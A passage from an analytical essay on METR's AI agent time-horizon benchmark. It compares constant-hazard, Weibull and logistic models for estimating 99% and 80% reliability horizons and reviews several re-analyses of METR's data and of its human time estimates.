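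Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and the suite has few judgment tasks. If the estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task estimated at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Nine days after the update, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), examined how errors in human times affect METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

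Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal reports a 99% horizon from the update. The new tasks also make one harder to measure. A high-reliability measurement needs many short tasks with unambiguous graders, but METR has added long tasks, some of which only a person can grade. Two careful reviewers can easily disagree about more than 1% of philosophical arguments. Filling a single bucket with 300 week-long tasks and timing one person on each would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Not publishing a 99% horizon is reasonable for an organisation that wants to know how fast the most capable agents are improving, but anyone who wants to run an agent unsupervised is left without the figure they need.

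### Whether the 99% horizon follows the same trend

Some evidence supports METR's expectation that horizons at higher success rates follow a similar trend. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons. A constant slope would produce this result, and would also make the 99% horizon grow at the same pace. In its March note, METR compared the usual model, which fits a separate slope to each agent, with a version that uses one common slope. The common-slope version better predicted results on families of tasks that METR had held back from the fit.

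This evidence comes from success rates far below 99%. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate measurements would be. The curve also treats the log-odds of success as a straight line. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%, so METR would have to extend the line to a point more than three times as far from 50% as 80% is.

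Failures unrelated to task length could break the pattern. If an agent misread 1.5% of all instructions, even on the shortest tasks, its 50% horizon could double five times while its 99% horizon stayed at zero. If its developer then fixed the misreadings, the 99% horizon could jump to several minutes in a single release, while the 50% horizon would barely move.

The two horizons also fall on different parts of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time barely get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 99% horizons of the best agents probably lie in or near this flat region. While an agent's 99% horizon crosses the region, an improvement that doubles its 50% horizon could multiply its 99% horizon several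 times. Growth would then slow again. METR's growth rates also depend on the choice of tasks. The change to the 1.1 suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Even if METR is right about the trend, the trend doesn't determine how long the 99% horizon is. With a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about 28 months after they reached 50%. The lag would be 17 months with a slope of 1.0 and 41 months with a slope of 0.4. Someone planning to hand over eight-hour jobs to agents would need to know which slope is right.

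METR could test its expectation without measuring a full 99% horizon. If all horizons grow together and the slope is 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure on a fixed set of tasks by about 0.55. If an agent fails 4% of a set of short tasks, its successors should fail 2.2% after one doubling, 1.2% after two and 0.7% after three. Three doublings would take about eleven months at the November pace. On 300 tasks, the number of failures would drop from twelve to two. If it stopped falling at five or six, reviewers could read those runs to find out whether the agents or the tasks caused the failures.

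## Toby Ord's half-life model and the attempt to calculate the 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, and estimating one from the 50% horizon requires an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however long it has already been working. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this assumption to METR's original data. The resulting curve fit the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fitted number per agent instead of two.

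### A constant chance of failure

Ord took the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet. These are minutes of human working time, so a task that takes a human an hour counts as 60 minutes even if the agent finishes it in six.

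If the hazard rate is a constant h, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(-h·t)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, and the agent's 50% horizon corresponds to an isotope's half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours succeeds on 50% of eight-hour tasks, 25% of 16-hour tasks and 12.5% of 24-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

To get the 99% horizon, write the formula down twice. At the 50% horizon, h·T50 = -ln(0.5) = 0.693. At the 99% horizon, h·T99 = -ln(0.99) = 0.01005. Dividing the second equation by the first removes h:

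T99/T50 = 0.01005/0.693 = 1/69

Under the half-life model, an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is 42 seconds.

Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps in sequence, and that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task. If so, the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. He also calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the lag would be about 22 months.

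The 50% and 80% horizons have nearly equal doubling times. The half-life model fits this pattern because halving a constant hazard rate doubles both horizons. Any other success curve that keeps its shape while stretching along the time axis would also fit.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is a better test. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study. A constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But it also predicts that every agent's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six, all higher than predicted. Ord presented the model as roughly true and asked for a formal comparison with other curves.

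### Hamilton's declining hazards

Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data in January with the Weibull distribution, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = exp(-(t/L)^k)

L sets the length scale and k sets how the hazard changes. With k = 1 the hazard is constant. With k above 1 it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. With k below 1 it falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first minute.

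Every AI model Hamilton tested had a k below 1. The most capable models had a k between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. More capable models had lower hazards throughout, but their k was no lower than that of weaker models.

This persuaded Ord because, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it extends. He describes the values of k as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for the most capable models.

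When two agents have the same 50% horizon, one with a declining hazard does worse on short tasks than one with a constant hazard, because its hazard starts higher. Suppose both agents succeed on half of eight-hour tasks, and the declining-hazard agent has k = 0.6. Over eight hours, both accumulate a total hazard of 0.693. The constant-hazard agent accumulates an eighth of that in the first hour, while the declining-hazard agent accumulates 29%. On one-hour tasks, the constant-hazard agent succeeds 92% of the time and the declining-hazard agent 82%. Past eight hours, the advantage reverses. The declining-hazard agent succeeds on 35% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 25% for the constant-hazard agent, and on 20% of 32-hour tasks, compared with 6%.

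The effect grows rapidly near 100%. For a Weibull curve the ratio becomes

T99/T50 = (1/69)^(1/k)

and with k = 0.6 this is about 1/1,160.

A curve can fit the human data on long tasks and still fail on short ones. Ord read a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half from METR's chart of human success rates. A constant hazard would then give 6% on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 gives 22%. However, it also gives only 95% on four-second tasks, and Epoch AI notes that people in the same study succeeded on these nearly every time. Many of the human failures on longer tasks had little to do with ability. People gave up out of boredom or after an interruption, and METR's payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or move on. The human k partly reflects those incentives, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is doubtful evidence that people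 correct their errors better than agents do.

Estimates of k for a single agent are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon for its time but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low k would explain this pattern, and Ord expected Hamilton's updated fit to show one. Instead, the fit gave it a k similar to those of other agents, and Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled".

### Three answers for one agent

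The table shows the horizons that each of the three curves gives for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, which is roughly the average for the original task suite according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The value of k is also 0.6, but only by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things.

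| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success rate on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 155 minutes | 7 minutes | 42 seconds | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 73 minutes | 25 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 35% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 97 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 10 seconds | 35% |

The highest 80% horizon is twice the lowest. The ratio rises to 17 at 99% and about 80 at 99.9%. A 99.9% horizon of half a second has no practical meaning, since nobody delegates tasks that short.

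Even if the Weibull curve is right, calculating the 99% horizon requires a precise value of k. This agent's 99% horizon rises from 25 seconds to more than four minutes as k goes from 0.6 to 0.9, Hamilton's range for the most capable models.

Epoch AI had made a similar calculation in 2025, when the best agents had 50% horizons of about an hour. It wanted to explain why they had not automated everyday work like writing emails, most of which takes less than an hour. Going from a 50% to an 80% success rate multiplies the odds of success by four, and in METR's data it also divided the horizon by about four. If that relationship holds at higher success rates, going from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 100 and divides the horizon by about 100, so a one-hour horizon shrinks to less than a minute. This is a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, and it would give the eight-hour agent a 99%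 horizon of just under five minutes. Epoch AI called the calculation a naive extrapolation and listed reliability as only one of three obstacles, alongside the narrow range of METR's tasks and the difficulty of separating real tasks from their context.

Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic fit's estimate. Hamilton's own post gives a tenfold gap and a hundredfold gap, and labels both as 99.9%, though the tenfold gap is presumably for 99%. In the table, the gap between the Weibull and logistic fits at 99% is only about sixfold.

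These gaps depend on the slopes as much as on the type of curve. If a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a logistic curve agreed exactly at both 50% and 80%, their 99% horizons would differ by only a factor of 2.2. If the horizons differ by a factor of 20, either the fits already disagree in the middle of the range or k is far below 0.6.

METR has fitted both curves to Claude Opus 4.6. After an adjustment for errors in the human times, the Weibull curve gave a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. The logistic curve gave 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. Extrapolating from each pair of horizons to 99% gives about 41 seconds for the Weibull curve and 71 seconds for the logistic curve. For this agent, the choice of curve changes the 99% horizon by less than a factor of 2, compared with Ord's factor of 20, though the adjustment is very uncertain.

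The disagreement matters less to a forecaster than to a user, who has to decide now which tasks to hand over. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, agents take 22 months to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length under a constant hazard, 28 months under the logistic curve, and 37 months under the Weibull curve. The 17-fold gap between the lowest and highest estimates of the 99% horizon therefore amounts to about 15 months of progress.

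### Agents that settle, or easy and hard tasks

Hamilton attributes a k below 1 to how agents work. On this account, models "don't accumulate errors and get worse" but overcome problems as they go, and an agent that has survived the early stages of a run has probably understood the task. That would be good news for long unattended runs, since most of the danger would come near the start, when a person could still be watching.

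The same curve can appear even if no agent improves during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks, at every length, are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that its hazard is constant within each kind, with a half-life of 80 hours on easy tasks and two hours on hard ones. Overall, it succeeds on 85% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 44% of 16-hour tasks. An agent with one constant hazard for all tasks and the same 50% horizon would succeed on 92%, 50% and 25%. So the first agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones, as a Weibull curve with k below 1 would predict, although its hazard never changes during any task. At eight hours it already fails nearly all the hard tasks, and easy ones make up 94% of its successes, so doubling the length to 16 hours lowers its success rate by only six percentage points.

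Ord described this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper but didn't return to it in his 2026 revision. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) made the argument exact by showing that any logistic curve of METR's kind with a slope of 0.69 or less is identical to some mixture of tasks with constant hazards. The slope meets that condition whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the ratios Kwa and colleagues found. Every Weibull curve with k below 1 is also identical to some mixture of this kind. In one of Zhao's simulations, all tasks had constant hazards but differed in difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave k = 0.53, which is similar to Hamilton's estimates.

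Zhao also proved that the curve is compatible with hazards that rise during every task, as long as the tasks differ enough. The fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't show that hazards decline during a task, however good the data.

Tasks clearly differ, since agents in METR's data usually either pass every run of a task or fail every run. Some of the apparent decline must come from these differences. It is harder to establish that all of it does, because an agent could also become less likely to fail as it works through a task.

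Repeated runs of the same task can help to show whether the hazard is constant during a task. With a constant hazard h, two runs of a task of length t both succeed with probability exp(-2h·t), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally hard task twice as long. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, so if hazards are constant, the rate at which two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks should match the rate at which one run succeeds on two-hour tasks. The rate of double success should be lower than that if hazards fall during a task, and higher if they rise.

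When Zhao applied this test to METR's runs, none of the main analyses showed a declining hazard for any agent, and several suggested rising hazards. In the 1.1 suite, nine of the ten agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes appeared to have rising hazards. But none did when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, so the evidence for a rise is fragile.

Estimating a hazard from METR's data requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, because METR scores only the end of each run and no task appears in the suite at two lengths. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers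 in the prompt. These were not agent tasks, but real long tasks may well start with more files and longer instructions than short ones. An agent's success rate could then fall with length even if its hazard stayed constant during each task.

The two explanations call for different decisions. If agents become less likely to fail as a run continues, a company should watch the first part of each run and can monitor the rest less closely. If the pattern comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, the company should find out which tasks are easy for the agent. In the invented example, the combined 99% horizon of 3.4 minutes describes neither group, since the horizon is 70 minutes on easy tasks and under two minutes on hard ones.

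### Choosing a curve

METR's existing data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic fits for 14 language models, using a score that penalises extra parameters, and each curve fit better for seven of them. METR tested both curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the two had similar errors. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, though he acknowledges that it fits slightly worse. If the mixture explains the falling hazard, there is much less reason for that preference, because mixing constant hazards can produce a logistic curve just as easily.

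Short tasks would be more informative. For the eight-hour agent, the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks is 0.14% with a constant hazard, 0.5% with the logistic curve and 1.7% with the Weibull curve. On 300 different tasks, the agent would fail an average of 0.4, 1.4 and 5 times, respectively. If none of the tasks were broken, 300 would often be enough to distinguish the Weibull curve from the other two. (Hamilton's estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tasks applies to much lower failure rates, around 0.01%.) But if 1% of the tasks were broken, they would add three failures under every curve. The logistic prediction would rise to 4.4, close to the 5 failures that the Weibull curve predicts without broken tasks. Choosing between the curves therefore requires the same large, nearly faultless set of short tasks that METR would need to measure a 99% horizon directly.

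All three curves probably have the wrong shape, because they ignore the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Curves that allow for it predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. The constant-hazard and logistic answers for the eight-hour agent, 7 minutes and 2.4 minutes, both fall inside it. If the stretch were completely flat, a difference of two failures in a thousand runs could change the 99% horizon by a factor of 15 or more. An agent with a 98.9% success rate across the stretch would have a horizon below 2 minutes, while one with a 99.1% success rate would have a horizon of at least 30 minutes.

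None of these curves can replace data near 99%. They do suggest, roughly, that the 99% horizon of an eight-hour agent, averaged over tasks like METR's, is probably minutes or seconds rather than hours. The billing company from the second section can't use them to determine whether the agent would complete its own eight-hour job every night. All three curves put that job's success rate at 50% because they give only the average for tasks of that length.

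## Re-analyses of METR's data and what the 80% horizon can show

Two agents can have the same 50% horizon and very different failure rates on shorter work. Suppose a shallow agent and a steep agent both have a 50% horizon of eight hours, but the shallow agent has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time and the steep agent has a slope of 1.2. The shallow agent is the eight-hour agent from the first section, with an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes. The steep agent gets from 50% to 80% in half as many halvings of human time, so its 80% horizon is about 215 minutes. The 99% horizons are about 2.4 minutes for the shallow agent and 34 minutes for the steep agent.

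| Human time of the task | Success rate, slope 0.6 | Success rate, slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 8% |

Both agents have a headline time horizon of eight hours, but the shallow agent fails about five times as often as the steep one on one-hour tasks and nearly 20 times as often on 15-minute tasks. Anyone delegating short jobs would want the steep agent. The shallow agent suits someone with a 32-hour problem who can easily check the answer, run the agent several times and keep whatever works.

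In this example, the agent with the steeper curve does better on short tasks and worse on long ones because logistic curves with the same 50% point can differ only in slope. A developer could halve a real agent's failures on one-hour tasks and change nothing else, but a logistic curve can represent that improvement only by shifting or tilting as a whole.

### Two numbers for a whole curve

Thomas Kwa raised this problem in his January note for METR. A logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit an agent's results on easy tasks and very hard tasks separately. As a result, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very hard tasks.

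Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts equal numbers of tasks at five lengths, and succeeds on 96% of the 15-minute tasks, 83% at one hour, 50% at four hours, 17% at 16 hours and 4% at 64 hours. A curve with a slope of 0.8 fits these results exactly and gives a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. The agent's successor does just as well on tasks of up to four hours, but succeeds on 30% of the 16-hour tasks and 25% of the 64-hour tasks. Refitting the curve gives a slope of about 0.5. The 50% horizon rises to seven hours, but the 80% horizon drops to 62 minutes and the 99% horizon drops from four and a half minutes to 45 seconds, even though the successor does at least as well at every length.

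Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. METR's first estimate, on the original task suite, gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published by then. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed this to Opus doing unusually well on the longer tasks, which flattened its curve. Opus solved roughly half of the four-to-16-hour tasks, but only about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, many of which were in cybersecurity. The two 80% horizons alone therefore don't show which agent was more reliable on half-hour jobs.

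Results on short tasks can also distort the estimate for long ones. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell. The suite has so few very long tasks that little data constrains a strong agent's curve at those lengths, so the curve there depends largely on its slope.

Until March 3, 2026, a setting in the fitting program penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR, the penalty generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong agents. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

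Kwa would prefer a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, constrained so that the predicted success rate never rises as tasks get longer. He says METR hadn't used one because the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought, the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and METR wanted a method that people could easily understand. Speed also mattered, because reproducing the results takes about 300,000 fits, mostly to calculate confidence intervals.

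### One slope for every agent

A simpler alternative is to give every agent the same slope, as Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, did in METR's March note. He started by pulling each agent's slope towards the average. The harder he pulled, the better the curves predicted results on task families he had left out, so he used one slope for all agents. This had the lowest prediction error of the methods he compared.

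The common slope is about 0.58 per doubling, which puts every agent's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon. For the same Opus 4.6 runs, using the common slope instead of the agent's own lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 96 minutes.

A shared slope removes the perverse effects of the two-number fit, because when the slope is fixed, an extra success on any task can only raise an agent's horizons. But it also rules out any difference in slope between the steep and shallow agents. If both were in the data, the fit would turn their different records into different 50% horizons, and which agent ranked higher would depend on how many short and long tasks the suite contained. The 80% horizon would add no information, since it would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

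Barry's result shows that METR has too few tasks to measure each agent's slope well, so ignoring the differences between slopes causes less error than estimating them badly. It doesn't show that the slopes are the same. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the finding with a different test, in which the common slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of prediction, including all three that concern the 80% horizon.

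Noisy slopes are an even bigger problem for the horizon proposed in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which depends directly on them. This horizon is the task length at which an agent's curve crosses the curve for the people who attempted METR's tasks, so the agent is more reliable than people on anything shorter. It doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

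The crossing point is a poor guide to reliability. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.45, which roughly matches the human results that Ord read from METR's chart. The steep agent's curve crosses theirs at about 22 hours and the shallow agent's at about 1,200 hours. The shallow agent therefore gets a horizon 55 times as long, even though it fails five times as often on one-hour tasks. This is because its curve is nearly parallel to the human one, so the two cross only at very long task lengths.

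### Typical tasks and random tasks

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) argued that METR's 80% horizon figures were about ten times too high.

Moss used item-response theory, a set of methods for scoring exams. The percentage of questions a student gets right depends on which questions are on the exam, so item-response theory estimates each student's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong students from weak ones. Moss treated agents as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. In his model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person takes to do it, but also has a random part, because two tasks that take a person an hour may not be equally hard for an AI.

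The random part was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was more than 20.

Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of *typical* difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a *random* task, averaged over easy and hard ones. Moss calls the second quantity marginal. The two are equal at 50%, where easy and hard tasks balance, but differ at higher success rates. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a typical task, an easier task can raise its success rate by at most ten percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 90.

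If the steep agent's slope of 1.2 describes tasks of typical difficulty, its 80% horizon on those tasks is 215 minutes. But if difficulty varies as much as Moss estimated, its 80% horizon on random tasks is about 100 minutes, almost the same as the shallow agent's 97. An agent whose success falls sharply with difficulty can therefore appear to have a shallow slope when a curve is fitted to tasks of mixed difficulty, much as Zhao's mixtures of easy and hard tasks looked like a declining hazard.

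Moss himself found a far wider gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a random-task horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes. For the best agents, he calculated a random-task horizon of around six minutes. This sounded short to him because he was used to models completing longer tasks in one go, but he was willing to believe it. He had assumed that METR's figures described typical tasks, and argued that people who use agents need the random-task figure.

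Kwa agreed that people need the random-task horizon, but replied that METR's method was already closer to that than to the typical horizon. METR fits its curve to every run on tasks of a given length, easy or hard. It never calculates the average difficulty of those tasks, so it could not produce a typical horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for Moss's typical horizon and 5 minutes for his random-task horizon. Kwa didn't know why the random-task figure was so low.

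A further reply in the same discussion explained how METR's simple curve could account for variation that it doesn't model. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, which makes the fitted slope shallower. METR's curve has therefore, in effect, already averaged over difficulty, while a model with an explicit term for difficulty has to do so afterwards.

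Barry, who had also built a Bayesian model, agreed with Moss that the random-task definition was the right one. But his 80% horizons for recent top agents were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from the human times, many of which are only estimates. If someone estimates an hour for a job that takes 15 minutes, the job looks like a surprisingly easy one-hour task. Moss's model treated such errors as variation in difficulty, while Barry handled the estimated tasks separately and defined his horizons on the timed ones. Barry also said that his 50% horizons were often somewhat higher than METR's, and that most of the differences were within the margin of error.

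Moss conceded that his description of METR's method as a typical horizon "is wrong", but suggested that METR's figure wasn't the random-task horizon either. He also accepted that errors in the estimated times could plausibly explain why his random-task horizons were shorter than Barry's. The updated post still has the tenfold claim in its title.

Errors in the human times probably explain only part of Moss's spread. If the errors are as large as METR's March figures suggest, they would account for nearly half of the variance among tasks with estimated times, but less than a tenth among tasks that three people had completed. The spread also seems too small to explain the gap that Moss reported. It lowered the steep agent's 80% horizon by a factor of about two, while his figures for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 22. His model also let tasks vary in how sharply they separate strong agents from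 weak ones, which could widen the gap, but nobody in the discussion worked out by how much.

Barry's later work for METR points to a smaller correction. In the March note, he added more random error to the human times, refitted the curves 200 times at each level of error, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons that error-free times would give. For Opus 4.6, this raised the 80% horizon by 9% and lowered the 50% horizon by 36%. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and he couldn't rule out any increase in 80% horizons between 0% and 50%. Still, both of his analyses suggest that METR's 80% horizons are somewhat too short, and neither supports cutting them by a factor of ten.

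The gap between the estimates matters less for forecasts than its size suggests. Moss calculated that switching from typical to random-task horizons would delay his predicted milestones by one to two years, because the switch lowers every agent's horizon by a similar factor. But a manager deciding whether to delegate half-hour jobs would make opposite decisions depending on whether the horizon was 5 minutes or 110 minutes.

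### A curve that bends

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian produced the most thorough re-analysis of the data behind the dispute, covering the whole 1.1 suite and 26 AI models. They used the kind of spline Kwa had wanted. Barry had tried one in March without much success, probably because he fitted a separate spline to each agent. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all agents together, so every run helped determine its shape.

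Their more elaborate model combines the spline with item-response theory. It estimates each task's difficulty from the results of every agent that attempted it, using the task's family and the time it takes humans as a guide. The spline converts human time into average difficulty for an AI, which changes little between 2 and 30 minutes.

They tested the models by dividing METR's task families into five groups, fitting on four and predicting the fifth. Some of their measures score a horizon directly. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. Raising the horizon adds penalties for failures and removes penalties for successes, so the total is lowest when the horizon is where the success rate crosses 80%. Both of their models did better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures.

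Most of the improvement came from agents of the GPT-4 era, whose 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest agents, the new curves and the common-slope curve nearly coincided. This is fairly strong evidence against the tenfold error Moss suggested. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model averages over tasks of different difficulty, the step Moss thought METR had left out, and this averaging makes little difference to the predicted success rates for strong agents.

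Their result does weaken comparisons between 80% horizons that fall inside the flat stretch, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and Opus 4.5's original 27. If 27-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than 15-minute ones, a small change in success rate can move an agent from one figure to the other. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is past the flat stretch, but its 95% horizon would still fall inside it, at about 5 minutes with the model's own slope or 15 with the common one. Each time agents improve enough to make one horizon meaningful, the horizon at the next level of reliability has the same problem.

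Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each agent without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published 50% horizons. The 50% horizon may therefore work best as an overall score on METR's suite that rises with better results on tasks of any length. This makes it useful for tracking general progress but is a drawback for measuring reliability, because an agent can get the same score by failing less on easy tasks or by succeeding more on hard ones. Nguyen and Fithian's own models share this limitation, since both assume a common slope.

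### Errors in the human times

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's human times were correct, as Moss had. In late November, ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption and carried the uncertainty in the times through to the horizons. The times are uncertain because only a few people completed some tasks, nobody finished others, and some people's attempts failed. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Systematic errors, as described earlier, had much larger effects.

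The two kinds of error affect the slope differently. If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, the 50% and 80% horizons are too long by that factor, so their ratio and the slope stay the same. Random errors give tasks of different true lengths similar recorded times, which flattens the curve. If every task had an error as large as METR's typical estimate, the steep agent's slope would appear to be about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and its measured 80% horizon would fall from 215 minutes to around 145, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

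Comparing slopes between suites is therefore risky. Moss, Barry, and Nguyen and Fithian all used the older tasks. An agent's slope could look shallower on the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November simply because most of that suite's human times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the range they studied, so the curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take people several days.

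### Looking at the failures directly

A large enough difference in reliability is easier to see in success rates on tasks of similar length than in horizons. On one-hour tasks, the steep agent succeeds 97% of the time and the shallow agent 86%. By the formula from the second section, there would be an 80% chance of detecting that difference if each agent attempted about 87 different tasks once. Fewer tasks would probably be enough if both agents attempted the same ones, because the agents would tend to fail on the same hard tasks. This comparison requires no assumption about the rest of the curve, and success on 32-hour tasks can't affect it.

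Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting agents' success rates at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, alongside the usual horizons. A reader interested in short jobs could then follow the one-hour line. But the lines come from fitted models with a common slope, so an agent that improved only on short tasks would appear to have improved at every length. Raw success rates, grouped by the time tasks take humans, would be better for finding such an agent. Nguyen and Fithian also plot these to check their curves.

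Even an accurate 80% horizon is a poor guide to how an agent will do on one particular task. In the example with Moss's spread of difficulties, the steep agent averages 80% on random tasks of about 100 minutes. It fails more often than it succeeds on about one in six of those tasks, and succeeds more than 99% of the time on about a quarter. A company whose task is in that quarter might safely leave it to the agent, but would have to run the task many times to learn that it could.

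## Tool-call syntax and error recovery: which gains reach the horizon figure

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are formatted requests to run a command, edit a file or use another program. A call fails if the model misnames a tool, omits a required argument or leaves a bracket open. The scaffold usually returns an error message, and the run continues if the model detects the problem and tries again. Error recovery means catching such a mistake, or a less obvious one, before it spoils the result.

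Suppose a developer trains the billing company's agent to write cleaner tool calls and undo more of its mistakes, and its failures drop from 4% of nights to 0.4%, or from about 15 nights a year to one or two. The agent's time horizon might hardly change, because the agent could already do the billing job, and better-formatted calls won't help it do a task it doesn't understand. If this argument is right, agents could become much more dependable while the best-known chart of their progress showed almost no improvement.

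The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* (April 2026) attributes much of the improvement that programmers noticed during 2025 to Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It argues that METR's chart missed this improvement because METR used other scaffolds. METR had in fact tested both, and the post now carries a correction. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) concludes from the earlier tests that the two products are probably no better than METR's own scaffolds. METR repeated the comparison with two models on its newer tasks, and the post's correction describes the difference for Claude Opus 4.5 as not significant.

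That result, which the post calls surprising, has at least two possible explanations. The commercial scaffolds may add little when an agent works alone on a well-specified task, or they may help in ways that a pass/fail score doesn't record, such as needing fewer corrections from the user. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so it neither supports nor refutes the argument about hidden gains.

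### METR's explanation of horizon growth

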